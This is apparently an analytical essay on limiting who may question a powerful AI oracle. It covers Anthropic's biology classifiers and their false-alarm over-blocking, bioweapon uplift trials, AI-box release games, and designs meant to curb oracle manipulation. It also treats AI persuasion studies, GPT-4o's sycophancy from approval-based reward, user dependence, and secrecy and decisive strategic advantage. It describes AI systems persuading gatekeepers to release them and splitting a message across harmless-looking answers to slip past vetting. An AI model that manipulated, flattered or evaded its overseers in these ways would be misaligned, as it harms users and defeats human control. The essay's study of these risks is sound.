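Anthropic's November 2026 release has both arrangements in a single model. Fable 5.2, the version on general sale, has classifiers that block most biology research tasks and hand the request to an older model, Opus 5. Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it. (Cybersecurity requests go through a similar screen.)

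A topic screen works only from the words of a question, so the developer is back in Armstrong's position, where the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is not relevant. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can type the same sentence, and the classifier has to treat them alike. If it is strict, it blocks the researcher too. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because so many of them had been false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic says that biology blocks fell by roughly another 40 per cent between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and that the protection is as robust as before. Outsiders can't easily check whether the protection is still as strong, but the size of the cuts suggests that for a time the screen was blocking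 a great many people with legitimate questions.

Screening also works only while it is switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure, in its August risk report, that its bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. A classical project would have counted the contractors as insiders and worried less about them. But the classical insiders were a handful of colleagues who asked a few carefully chosen questions, so their example offers little reassurance about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result.

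Trained scientists can also cause concern. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) adds that state-backed research groups were among the users. This is the company's account of its own customers, and "could support" covers many kinds of work. If the account is broadly right, a check on credentials alone might have admitted these people, since they were working scientists. Anthropic identified them by how they used the system, which it could see because their questions passed through its own computers. It could not have seen this if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

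### What the biology experiments found

The argument for narrow access depends on the premise that some answers are dangerous, which researchers have tested most directly in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test, a randomised trial of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind public assistants. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques, spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without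 safety classifiers.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could hardly have detected a real effect on this outcome. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. They later calculated that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

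After seeing how few people finished, the researchers designed a more sensitive analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and a slight disadvantage, and it probably rules out a gain above 2.6-fold. The people with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner.

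The participants' behaviour explains some of this. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and a beginner has no way to notice. People with AI ordered their materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because it's easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone's hands. By the end, people with AI thought less of its help, while those without it had become surer that it would have helped.

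Novices do much better on computer-based ("in silico") biology tasks when they have AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent and multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The exception was a long-form virology exercise, where novices scored 0.582 without AI and 0.534 with it, which was statistically about the same.

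Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025 the models could supply much of the thinking but much less of the hands-on work. The results don't contradict each other, because the studies measure different things. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some steps. Its strongest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were added only in about the last two weeks. No comparable trial of the 2026 models, which are much stronger, seems to have appeared.

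### Anthropic's two thresholds

For more recent models, the public has to rely mainly on the developers' own judgements. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, describing the tests it ran, and its Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to capability thresholds. Two of these thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that have been made before and have serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons.

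Anthropic began erring on the side of caution before the trial started. In its 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the company said it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help at the level its rules then called ASL-3, and it released the model with the stricter safeguards for that level. This was a much weaker claim than saying it had found such help. Participants in the Hong trial used models of that generation with the classifiers off, and did little better than people with a search engine. Anthropic may have been too cautious, or the trial may have been too small.

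By 2026 Anthropic had taken a firmer position, judging that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it gave specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time. In its July card, Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not those of CB-2. It had judged, with some uncertainty, that the cheaper Sonnet 5 could give "limited" help to people who otherwise lacked the ability. But it treats the successor, Sonnet 5.5, as a CB-1 model and released it with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. The classical proposals would have kept a machine with this capability confined, whereas Anthropic now sells it as a mid-priced product with a topic screen.

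The CB-2 threshold has been less clear. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the revised wording requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test appears harder to meet, so a model that fails it might have met the old one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the changes to its policy.

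Anthropic says that no model has crossed it, but is less confident of this than it used to be. In June it said its judgement on Mythos 5 was much less clear than for previous models, and it thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the finding on Mythos 5.1, noted how heavily such findings depend on labour-intensive exercises with human experts. The newest automated test for CB-2 it knew of dated from May.

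The latest exercise, with Mythos 5.2, illustrates the evidence behind these judgements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the results from the system card. Expert teams had 16 hours to write a report on a stand-in problem, such as one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card describes a model that is good at finding literature and running calculations but poor at telling which details matter and which ideas are new. Zvi agrees that the threshold has not been crossed, but complains that nobody has said what number would cross it. The complaint is fair, because a threshold that is always higher than the latest result can't restrict anything.

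### The objection that everything is already public

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that restricting access protects little, because the facts are already in textbooks and journals. Bostrom himself noted in 2011 that the genomes of Ebola, Marburg, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were in the public domain. On this view, if a determined person can look something up, refusing to say it only inconveniences everybody else.

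The usual reply is that finding, assembling and explaining scattered facts is most of the work, and an oracle does this for its user. The hydrogen bomb article was damaging because somebody had pieced the mechanism together. Both studies can test this reply because their comparison groups had the public internet, so any gain in the AI group was a gain over public knowledge. On computer-based problems, AI improved the odds of success fourfold, which supports the reply. In the laboratory the gain was around 1.4 times, and there may have been none. So the sceptic was largely right about beginners doing laboratory work in 2025, but the sceptic's argument is weaker for better-trained users, who can spot a wrong reagent and ask the next question. Hong and colleagues suggest this difference in expertise as one explanation for their result.

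The objection that people could look the answers up elsewhere applies only to CB-1, which covers weapons whose production is already documented. There is nothing to look up for CB-2, or for the answers that would make a superintelligent oracle worth building. Topic screening is also difficult in these cases, because the people who train a classifier have to know roughly what danger looks like, and a new method may resemble nothing in their examples. Restricting who receives the answers works even when nobody can tell which ones are dangerous.

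## Protecting the people who talk to the system from manipulation

Choosing recipients well can keep a dangerous answer from spreading, but it doesn't prevent the oracle from giving a dishonest one. The classical authors also worried about an oracle that would choose its answers for their effect on the reader. A discreet cardiologist can be trusted with a list of dangerous drug combinations, but her discretion won't protect her from a machine that tells her whatever will make her serve its goals.

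### An argument with four premises

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong calls social engineering the oracle's "most dangerous tool". The case for letting only a few people talk to the machine is scattered over several texts, and it needs four premises:

- The oracle has preferences about the world, so it gains something if people act in one way and not another.
- It can model the person questioning it well enough to work out what will move her.
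- That person can release it or extend its reach.
- People differ in how well they resist.

If all four claims are true, a project should let only a few people question the oracle, choose them for their resistance to manipulation, and keep the exchanges short. Each extra person gives the oracle another chance to find someone it can win over, just as each extra recipient of a secret makes a leak more likely.

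Armstrong describes one way a machine built to answer questions could come to have preferences about other things. If people train the oracle by rewarding the answers they approve of, it learns that certain replies earn more reward, which gives it a reason to build a detailed model of the people giving the rewards. So the training teaches manipulation even if the trainers only mean to teach good answers. To illustrate how well the oracle could model its questioner, he asks us to imagine a committee of extremely clever and convincing people who work together perfectly and can research every reply thoroughly before the operator notices a delay.

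The premise about release comes from the classical set-up itself, in which the people who type in the questions are also the gatekeepers.

Looking for "the least corruptible gatekeeper" assumes that some people resist manipulation better than others, but nobody defends that assumption. Yudkowsky's position undermines it. In the dialogue that opens his page on the AI-box experiment, the sceptic of boxing says that "Humans are not secure", and that a mind both faster and better than ours could probably take over a human one through a text-only terminal. If that is true of everyone, screening cannot find people who could safely question the system. Choosing people for their resistance helps only against a system that can persuade some of them and not others, so the argument for a small, screened team is strongest for systems of moderate persuasive power. The classical proposals were mostly about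 far more persuasive systems, but today's assistants may fall within that moderate range.

### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky tested the claim in two games in 2002. In each, he played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, and they talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could decide beforehand to refuse whatever the AI said. Both gatekeepers let the AI out, even though Yudkowsky had offered to pay them if they held out, $10 in the March game and $20 in the July game.

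Armstrong gives the total as three releases in five games and mentions only the $10 reward. Yudkowsky describes the other three games in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!* People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, so a gatekeeper who gave in stood to lose real money. Yudkowsky won the first of these games and lost the next two. He then stopped because he disliked how he behaved once he was losing.

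After the second game he wrote down a protocol. The person playing the AI couldn't offer or threaten anything in real life, and won only if the gatekeeper released the AI knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper had to keep talking until the time was up. He alone had the authority to release the system, and he couldn't consult friends or demand that the AI convince a committee.

The games refute the idea that anyone who has firmly decided to say no can keep saying it, because two people who were sure of this turned out to be wrong. They support very little else. Even if the five games were a random sample, which they weren't, a 95 per cent interval for the release rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. These players were confident, but they also took the subject seriously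 enough to argue about it for two hours, and somebody who found the idea silly might have been much harder to persuade. Yudkowsky thought the later players were merely curious.

Nobody outside the games knows what the players said, because the rules forbid either side to reveal more than the outcome. Yudkowsky didn't want people to read the transcript and decide that they would have held out. That is understandable, but it also means nobody can check whether the winning arguments would work on a real operator or only on someone playing a game. He himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Other people have played since, and one of them describes the experience in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Such accounts probably overstate how often gatekeepers give in, because people are less likely to write about a game in which the gatekeeper said no for two hours.

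The AI-box game is limited as evidence about how many people should talk to an oracle, mainly because it puts one person alone with the AI for two hours. The 2012 rules advised against long, undirected conversations and called for independent experts to check the answers, so the game shows roughly what could happen to a project that ignored them. Yudkowsky listed some variants with committees, including one in which the AI must convince a majority of the gatekeepers, but he left them for others to try.

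### Three gatekeepers and a thousand short answers

Suppose three gatekeepers must all agree before the oracle gets out, and it has a 1 per cent chance of persuading any one of them. If their judgements are independent, its chance of persuading all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If a single argument would persuade either all of them or none, the oracle's chance is still 1 per cent, and the second and third gatekeepers add no protection.

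Real teams presumably fall somewhere in between. Let c be the chance that all three share the weakness that the argument exploits. Then the chance of release is roughly

P = c × 0.01 + (1 − c) × 0.000001

With c at 1 per cent, P is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if the gatekeepers failed independently. With c at 10 per cent, it is about one in a thousand. Nearly all of this risk comes from the shared weakness, so adding a fourth gatekeeper with the same weakness would barely reduce it. A project therefore gains more from choosing gatekeepers who think differently from one another than from adding more of them. Screening may even increase the risk, because a project that gives every candidate the same test will tend to hire people who resemble each other.

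The calculation also shows that the risk of manipulation isn't always a reason to keep numbers small. If all the keyholders must agree, adding more can't make a release more likely. Adding people who can act alone does increase the risk. If any one of the three could release the oracle, the chance of release would be nearly 3 per cent. In the classical picture, the same people ask the questions and hold the keys, so it is easy to overlook that the risk of manipulation is a reason to limit the number of questioners but not the number of keyholders.

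Requiring operators to vote on releasing the oracle also guards only against its release. If the oracle persuades one operator that a bad treaty is safe to sign, it can cause harm without a vote ever being held.

The advice to keep exchanges short has a firmer basis, because information can be counted. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. An answer of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so a thousand such answers carry at most about 1,600. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If it picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a token can carry up to 16.6 bits. A 500-token reply, which is less than a page, can carry about 8,300 bits, or five times as much as the thousand restricted answers.

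These figures are upper limits, because most strings of tokens are gibberish and a reply in normal English is much more predictable than a random string. But even at four bits per token, the reply would carry 2,000 bits, which is still more than all the restricted answers. People also rarely stop at one reply. An evening's chat with twenty replies has, at the upper limit, the capacity of about 100,000 restricted answers.

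Restricting an oracle's answers to a few bits limits how much hidden information it could get past its readers, but not how much any one answer matters. Armstrong notes that an oracle with only a few possible replies could still manipulate people through the content of those replies, and so push human development in a particular direction. A false "no" to the question of whether the migraine drug harms the heart would use less than two bits and could keep a dangerous medicine on sale for years.

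### Two oracles with less reason to manipulate

Screening people and shortening answers make manipulation harder. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for designs in which the oracle either gains nothing from manipulating people or has no manipulative answers available. They deliberately assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, escape would bring it the greatest possible reward, and at least one answer it could give if unrestricted would lead to its release.

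Their "counterfactual" oracle earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. In the case of the migraine drug, it would work like this:

1. The staff ask for a number that they can measure later, such as how many patients on the drug will go to hospital with heart trouble next year.
2. The oracle answers, without knowing whether anyone will see what it wrote.
3. Usually the staff switch it off with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
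4. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everybody. The authors call this an "erasure". An automatic process waits until the year is over, compares the answer with the true number and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where F is the true number, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if there wasn't. S is a "proper scoring rule", meaning a score whose expected value is highest when the oracle reports its honest expectation of F. A common example is −(F − o)², which penalizes the square of the error. Since the oracle gets no reward when a person reads the answer, it can't increase its reward by influencing that person. Its best strategy is to forecast accurately for the case in which the answer stays hidden.

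The forecast therefore describes a world in which nobody has seen it. If the oracle predicts 400 hospital admissions and the regulator withdraws the drug, the real number will be much lower. That suits the staff in this example, who wanted to know what would happen if they did nothing. In other cases the mismatch is a nuisance. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies whose investors and customers reacted to its predictions. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the prediction. When people did see it, their reaction raised the company's profit, so a company that would have earned 6, as the network predicted, earned 7.8.

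People always read the "low-bandwidth" oracle's answer, but it can choose only from a short list of answers that the staff believe to be harmless. Its reward has to depend on the present question alone, because an oracle also rewarded for later answers could spread a dangerous message over several harmless replies. Two oracles could do the same between them. Suppose the staff trust any message of up to 5 bits, and have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half is safe alone, but the staff haven't vetted the 1,024 messages that the two halves can form together. Under the proposal, the staff may split a question this way only if they can verify the first half and settle its reward before they ask for the second.

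The counterfactual oracle's reward is zero whether one person reads its answer or a billion do, so extra readers give it no extra incentive to manipulate. But the design requires control over who asks. During an erasure, nobody may put the same question to another oracle, because the first might then forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Ten colleagues can keep that rule, but among millions of customers, somebody who received a blank would ask again, and somebody else would probably have asked the same question just before. The design also handles only questions that an automatic process can score afterwards, which excludes most of what people want to discuss with an assistant.

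The safety of a low-bandwidth oracle depends more directly on the size of its audience. Armstrong and O'Rourke want questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it, and stock tips show why this is difficult. Suppose the oracle names the company whose shares will do best next week. If one investor buys a few shares in response, the ranking hardly changes. If a million people read the answer, their buying may put the company at the top, and the oracle will have caused the outcome rather than predicted it. A question that is safe with a few readers can therefore be unsafe with many, even when every possible answer is harmless in itself.

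### Persuasion without a door to open

Customers of a public assistant can't release it. At most, a customer can extend its reach within her own life, for instance by giving it access to her email, so by the classical argument it would gain little by manipulating her. But an assistant that talks to more than a billion people already has great reach, and it would matter a good deal if it could change what they believe, buy and vote for.

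In 2017, the only example Armstrong and O'Rourke could point to was news feeds that confirm what their users already think, which they called very weak manipulative oracles. Researchers have since measured much stronger persuasion by AI. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, these people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. They rated the proposal again after the conversation, which typically took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

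| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the second experiment, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their score rose slightly, to 9.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the AI stayed ahead.

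The AI normally wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while a debater wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Although the experiment did not involve oracles, this is good evidence for the classical advice to keep exchanges short. It also shows the limits of that advice, since the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion.

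The likely reason is that a fast writer can make more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed-down version. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study with 76,977 British participants and 17 models, similarly found that tailoring an argument to the individual mattered less than including more information, and that the most persuasive models and prompts tended to be the least accurate.

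These results weaken the premise that an oracle manipulates its questioner by modelling them. Armstrong imagined it guessing each person's weakness, but the systems of 2025 and 2026 were persuasive with arguments that could have been given to anyone. Hiding the operators' personalities from such a system would achieve little, but limiting the length of its replies would help.

There is less support for the idea that a project could find people who resist persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), but it was positive and significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. That comparison measures the AI's advantage, not how far people resist persuasion in general. More worryingly, people's sense that their partner had lied to them barely correlated with how many of the claims were false (0.05).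 An operator's confidence that she would notice a lie is therefore poor evidence that she would. Checking by independent experts, which the 2012 paper recommended, doesn't depend on her noticing.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more. These results call for caution because the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in September 2026, the AI's effect on political attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect on attitudes and both effects on donations were no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to strangers, and few voters will give a campaign's chatbot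 14 minutes of attention.

These experiments can't show whether an AI would try to persuade anyone without being told to, because the researchers instructed it to. They show that AI can persuade people and that this ability is for sale. Whoever writes the instructions can supply the AI's preferences, including company staff who alter the model.

People also return to an assistant daily, unlike the participants in these experiments, and its customers pay for long, open-ended conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. If they do, the small effect that remained after some months would be a poor guide to the effect of daily use.

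### When the reader's approval is the reward

Armstrong's warning about training on human feedback came true in a mild form in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025).

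One of the changes was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The new signal came only from people who had read the answer and reacted to it, whereas a counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

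Training on approval made GPT-4o more likely to give replies that pleased people, whether or not those replies were true. This counts as manipulation in the sense of answers chosen for their effect, even if GPT-4o had no plans or preferences about the world. The classical argument assumes an oracle that wants something, which is a stronger assumption than it needs.

OpenAI's gatekeepers also behaved in a way that the AI-box experiment doesn't cover. They released the model because of its effect on other people, and it didn't have to persuade any of the gatekeepers directly. Some expert testers had told colleagues that the model felt slightly off, though they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had named sycophancy as the problem. But the automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it because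 of those users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The episode supports using screened testers, who noticed that something was wrong when the public didn't, but it also shows that they are useful only if somebody listens to them. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems of this kind, even when user tests look good.

It is hard to remove flattery by asking users for feedback when they like being flattered. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations with a tool that summarises them without showing anyone the raw text. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this got higher approval than average.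 Even a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the worse reply.

### Dependence

In his abstract, Armstrong lists "simply becoming dependent" on the oracle as a human vulnerability, along with traps and social engineering. He feared that people might not dare to switch the oracle off, in which case it wouldn't need to persuade a gatekeeper of anything.

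The best evidence from real conversations again comes from Sharma and colleagues. The most common severe problem was severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Some users treated Claude as an authority, asking its permission for everyday decisions. Others had it write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and sent them almost unchanged. A few users who sent such messages later said that they regretted it and that the words hadn't been their own.

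Such rates would be reassuring in a team of ten, but if each of ChatGPT's weekly users had one conversation a week, and one in a thousand went this way, that would be 1.2 million conversations a week. The calculation uses a rate from a different product, and that rate is an upper limit. It also counts conversations that could lead to harm, because the researchers could seldom see what the users did next. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, though any resulting bias would probably make the problem look smaller. The share of moderate and severe cases in the rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but either the models or the people who send feedback may have changed.

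Trials that follow people over time give weaker results than one might hope. In the four-week trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), participants ended up slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Their emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it increased. Every participant used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain part of the change. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews earlier trials, including one in which longer conversations went with more loneliness and more dependence, though this may be because lonely people talk for longer.

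It isn't clear how to measure dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, participants' reports of their own behaviour didn't match some of the existing scales, especially those that rely on time spent. Someone who uses an assistant all day for work may depend on it the way she depends on a spreadsheet, while someone who uses it for ten minutes every night may depend on it heavily.

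The clearest cases come from companion chatbots, which companies design for emotional closeness. In the small qualitative study *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), emotional dependence occurred alongside what the researchers call relational harm 25 times, the third most frequent co-occurrence with that harm. One participant complained to a chatbot that it no longer sent the messages, flowers and poems it used to.

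Users' attachment to a model bears on Armstrong's fear about the off switch. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update in about a day, so a company can still take back a popular model, at least when users have had it for less than a week and an older version is ready to replace it. Losing a familiar model is harder on people who have had longer to get attached. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by a Reddit user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one AI companion over more than a year. When an update made it colder and more distant, the user grieved for it, despite knowing that it wasn't human, and left. Armstrong's operators would have had no such history to lose, because they reset their machine after every run.

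## Secrecy while one project is ahead

The argument for secrecy, unlike the arguments about harmful answers and manipulation, depends on other groups also being able to build an oracle. Everyone who uses the oracle learns that it exists and roughly what it can do, so a project with rivals may want as few users as possible.

### The strategic window

The strategic window is the period in which one project has a capability that its rivals lack. What the project can do in that time depends on how far ahead it is. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough to let a project dominate the world completely. Such a project could choose whether to form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

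It's hard to say whether anyone has ever been in this position. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), her notes on Bostrom's chapter about leads, one participant suggested that the United States may have been while it alone had the atomic bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

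Bostrom thinks the size of a lead depends mainly on the speed of the "takeoff", the rise from human-level ability to something far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before any other begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time. For six technologies that the superpowers raced to develop in the twentieth century, he found that the leader was between one and sixty months ahead of the next country. Those leads are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

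In between, a modest head start can become a huge one, because growth that feeds on itself speeds up. Bostrom gives a simple model of this. Let I be the system's capability and c the effort that people put into improving it, measured in the same units. At first people do nearly all the work, and capability doubles every 18 months. As the system improves, it adds its own effort to theirs, and the work also gets easier, so that

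dI/dt = I × (c + I)

Bostrom calls the moment when the system contributes as much as the people do (I = c) the crossover. If t is the number of months since then, the solution is

I = c × 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18))

The table compares a rival four months behind the leader with one seven weeks behind, assuming that each follows the leader's curve and learns nothing from the leader.

| Months after crossover | Leader's capability (crossover = 1) | Leader's multiple of a rival four months behind | Leader's multiple of a rival seven weeks behind |
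|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 17 | 25 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 17.9 | 259 | 44 | 18 |

The formula gives infinite capability at 18 months, so it must stop holding before then, and Bostrom offers it only as an illustration. But it shows why someone who expected this kind of takeoff would care so much about a few months.

The model also assumes secrecy. The economist Robin Hanson observed on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that Bostrom's leading project apparently doesn't share its innovations, while the tools available to everyone else hardly improve. If the leader published its methods or sold its tools, the rival's curve would rise too.

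### Why the project would tell nobody

The owners of the first working oracle would have great power, even though it only answers questions. They could ask it how to improve their chips, where a competitor's defences are weak or how to design a better AI. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) consider both the advantage of moving first and the danger of attacks on the project. The advantage increases the danger, because the more an oracle is worth to its owners, the more a rival gains by stealing, wrecking or copying it.

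Copying is the more likely of these. Bostrom notes that in the races he studied, the lagging country often relied on espionage and published information, and that the fear of falling behind made it try harder. A rival that knows an oracle works can fund the same approach without worrying that it is a dead end.

Attacks would most likely come from states. Bostrom expects governments that foresee a rapid takeoff to watch the leading projects and perhaps take them over. A large project would be easy to monitor, but, in Grace's summary, authorities might struggle to trace a small one designed to be secret from the start. Some recent writers on deterrence predict that states will sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, by hacking the project or, in extreme cases, bombing its data centres. A project that took this threat seriously would have even more reason to hide.

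A small team is also better at keeping secrets, since each extra person who knows one makes a leak more likely. Bostrom counts the difficulty of keeping trade secrets among the limits on the growth of human organisations. He thinks an AI made up of many copies of itself would not have this problem, because it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe. He also says that a project worried about secrecy might prefer its own computers to rented ones in the cloud.

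Secrecy, like boxing, calls for a small team with its own hardware and no customers. Boxing protects the world from the machine, but secrecy protects the project from outsiders, so even a project with a perfectly harmless oracle would have a reason to keep it secret.

Secrecy can start an unnecessary race, a danger the classical authors might have weighed more heavily. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one, but Germany had decided in 1942 against an effort on that scale. Between 1957 and 1962 the United States built up its long-range missiles to match an expected Soviet build-up that Soviet leaders had decided against in 1958. In both cases American planners couldn't tell that the other side had dropped out.

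### The rival who doesn't use a box

Even if a careful project confines its oracle perfectly, that does nothing about an unconfined system that a careless project switches on a year later. The literature on boxing has a serious gap on this problem. Chalmers, Yampolskiy, and Babcock et al. all discuss how to contain a system and whether anyone could, but say little or nothing about what happens when another project doesn't try.

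One researcher, answering this complaint in an online discussion, said that everybody who had done useful work on oracles took the point for granted. The researcher said it would be a disaster if several organisations had an oracle for any length of time, and that the real problem was whether someone with the only oracle for six months could use it to make the world safe. The researcher thought that authors had kept this out of their journal articles because it sounds like asking to be allowed to run the universe. The claim is hard to check because it concerns beliefs that people didn't publish. If it is correct, the whole purpose was to use the oracle while only one project had one, and the small team was there to do so before others caught up.

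By 2018 some of these writers were discussing the idea openly. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) considers the possibility that superintelligence will lead to a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build once invented. One response it mentions is to prefer paths of development that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which the actor could use if necessary to "stabilize the world". The actor might centralize control of the dangerous technology, or set up enough monitoring to catch anyone who tried to use it. The paper also lists the more conventional option of strengthening international institutions, and doesn't say who the actor should be.

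That omission matters because whoever could stabilize the world could also abuse the position. Even with good intentions, the plan needs an oracle that is useful enough to change world politics within months and safe enough for its owners to rely on from the start. The 2012 rules would slow the plan down badly. A project that publishes its questions in advance cannot keep its existence secret, and one that waits for panels of independent experts uses up its lead.

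### The argument over openness

Writers on AI safety discussed secrecy most fully in 2016 and 2017, prompted by the founding of OpenAI. The company had put openness in its name, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, argued that the best protection against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI. In *Clopen AI* (2016), the researcher Viktoriya Krakovna reported disagreement on the subject both within and outside the AI safety community. She wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of giving only a few people the power to build general AI and decide its values.

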